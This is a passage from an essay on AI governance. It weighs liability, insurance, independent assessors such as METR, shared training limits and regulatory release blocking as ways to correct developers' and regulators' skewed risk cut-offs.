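Liability works best for harms a company can afford, such as a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so a developer worth $1.1 trillion would bear only 7% of the harm from a $16 trillion disaster. If it paid all of S, its cut-off would be almost 15 times too high. Victims would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker, and some could not.

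The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller incidents to make up the difference. Suppose one kind of minor incident happens 100 times for every $16 trillion catastrophe. A court could make the developer pay $160 billion for each minor incident, which would cover the catastrophe in advance. But few judges would award that much for something like the Hugging Face breach.

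Insurance makes more money available and gives the insurer a financial reason to estimate p accurately. A developer with weak safeguards would pay higher premiums, and so would pay some of the cost of a future miss in advance. But insurers have little data, and some have asked to exclude AI risks altogether. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to settle those requests quickly and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

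### Assessors who can publish

An outside assessor discourages convenient judgments by exposing them, which damages the developer's reputation before any disaster happens. S and H stay the same. METR's reviews show that this can work, because without them the public would not have known that the private estimate was so close to two.

The terms an assessor works under matter a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR controlled its own conclusions in the November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).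 Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern and also a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. They have to take METR's word, which METR itself considers far from ideal.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and nobody can yet carry out the top two. An assessor also depends on the company for future access, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

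Companies could instead agree on a common trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that this one does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A shared limit would stop a company from quietly changing its own, but developers that each bear a tenth of H would still tend to agree on a limit that is too high.

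### Testing with the power to block

Mandatory testing by a body that can block a release takes the decision away from the developer. The developer and its customers still pay S, but the developer can no longer save that money by judging its own model harmless. Only this remedy can stop a release before harm occurs, so it suits disasters too large for any company to pay for.

The usual objection is that regulators have skewed incentives of their own. An official who approves a dangerous product faces an inquiry, while one who delays a good product rarely hears from the people it would have helped. If a regulator feels all of H but only a tenth of S, its cut-off will be 0.01%, ten times too low. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 over a bypass that apparently added little to attackers' abilities suggests that the worry has some basis.

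Drug regulation offers mixed evidence. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the US regulator should accept, given the burden of each disease. The conventional limit is 2.5% for every disease. They found this much too cautious for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had few treatments, and put the best limit there at 24% to 28%. It was slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, where they put the best limit at 1.2% to 1.5%.

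The two mistakes also differ in size. If the cut-off is ten times too high, a developer can release a model whose chance of danger is just under 1%, which saves 1 but adds almost 10 in expected harm. If it is ten times too low, a regulator can block a model whose chance of danger is just over 0.01%, which loses 1 to prevent about 0.1 in expected harm. The developer's worst error therefore has a net loss of about 9 per model, compared with about 0.9 for the regulator's. An overcautious regulator could still do more damage overall if nearly all models fell in the range it wrongly blocked, or if its procedures were so slow that they increased S.

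Several design choices would limit that damage. The law could set a deadline, after which a model may go on sale unless the regulator has published its reasons for blocking it. The regulator could order a narrow filter when a full block is unnecessary. The law could also require the regulator to publish an estimate of what users and patients lose from each delay, so that the losses from false alarms are on record.
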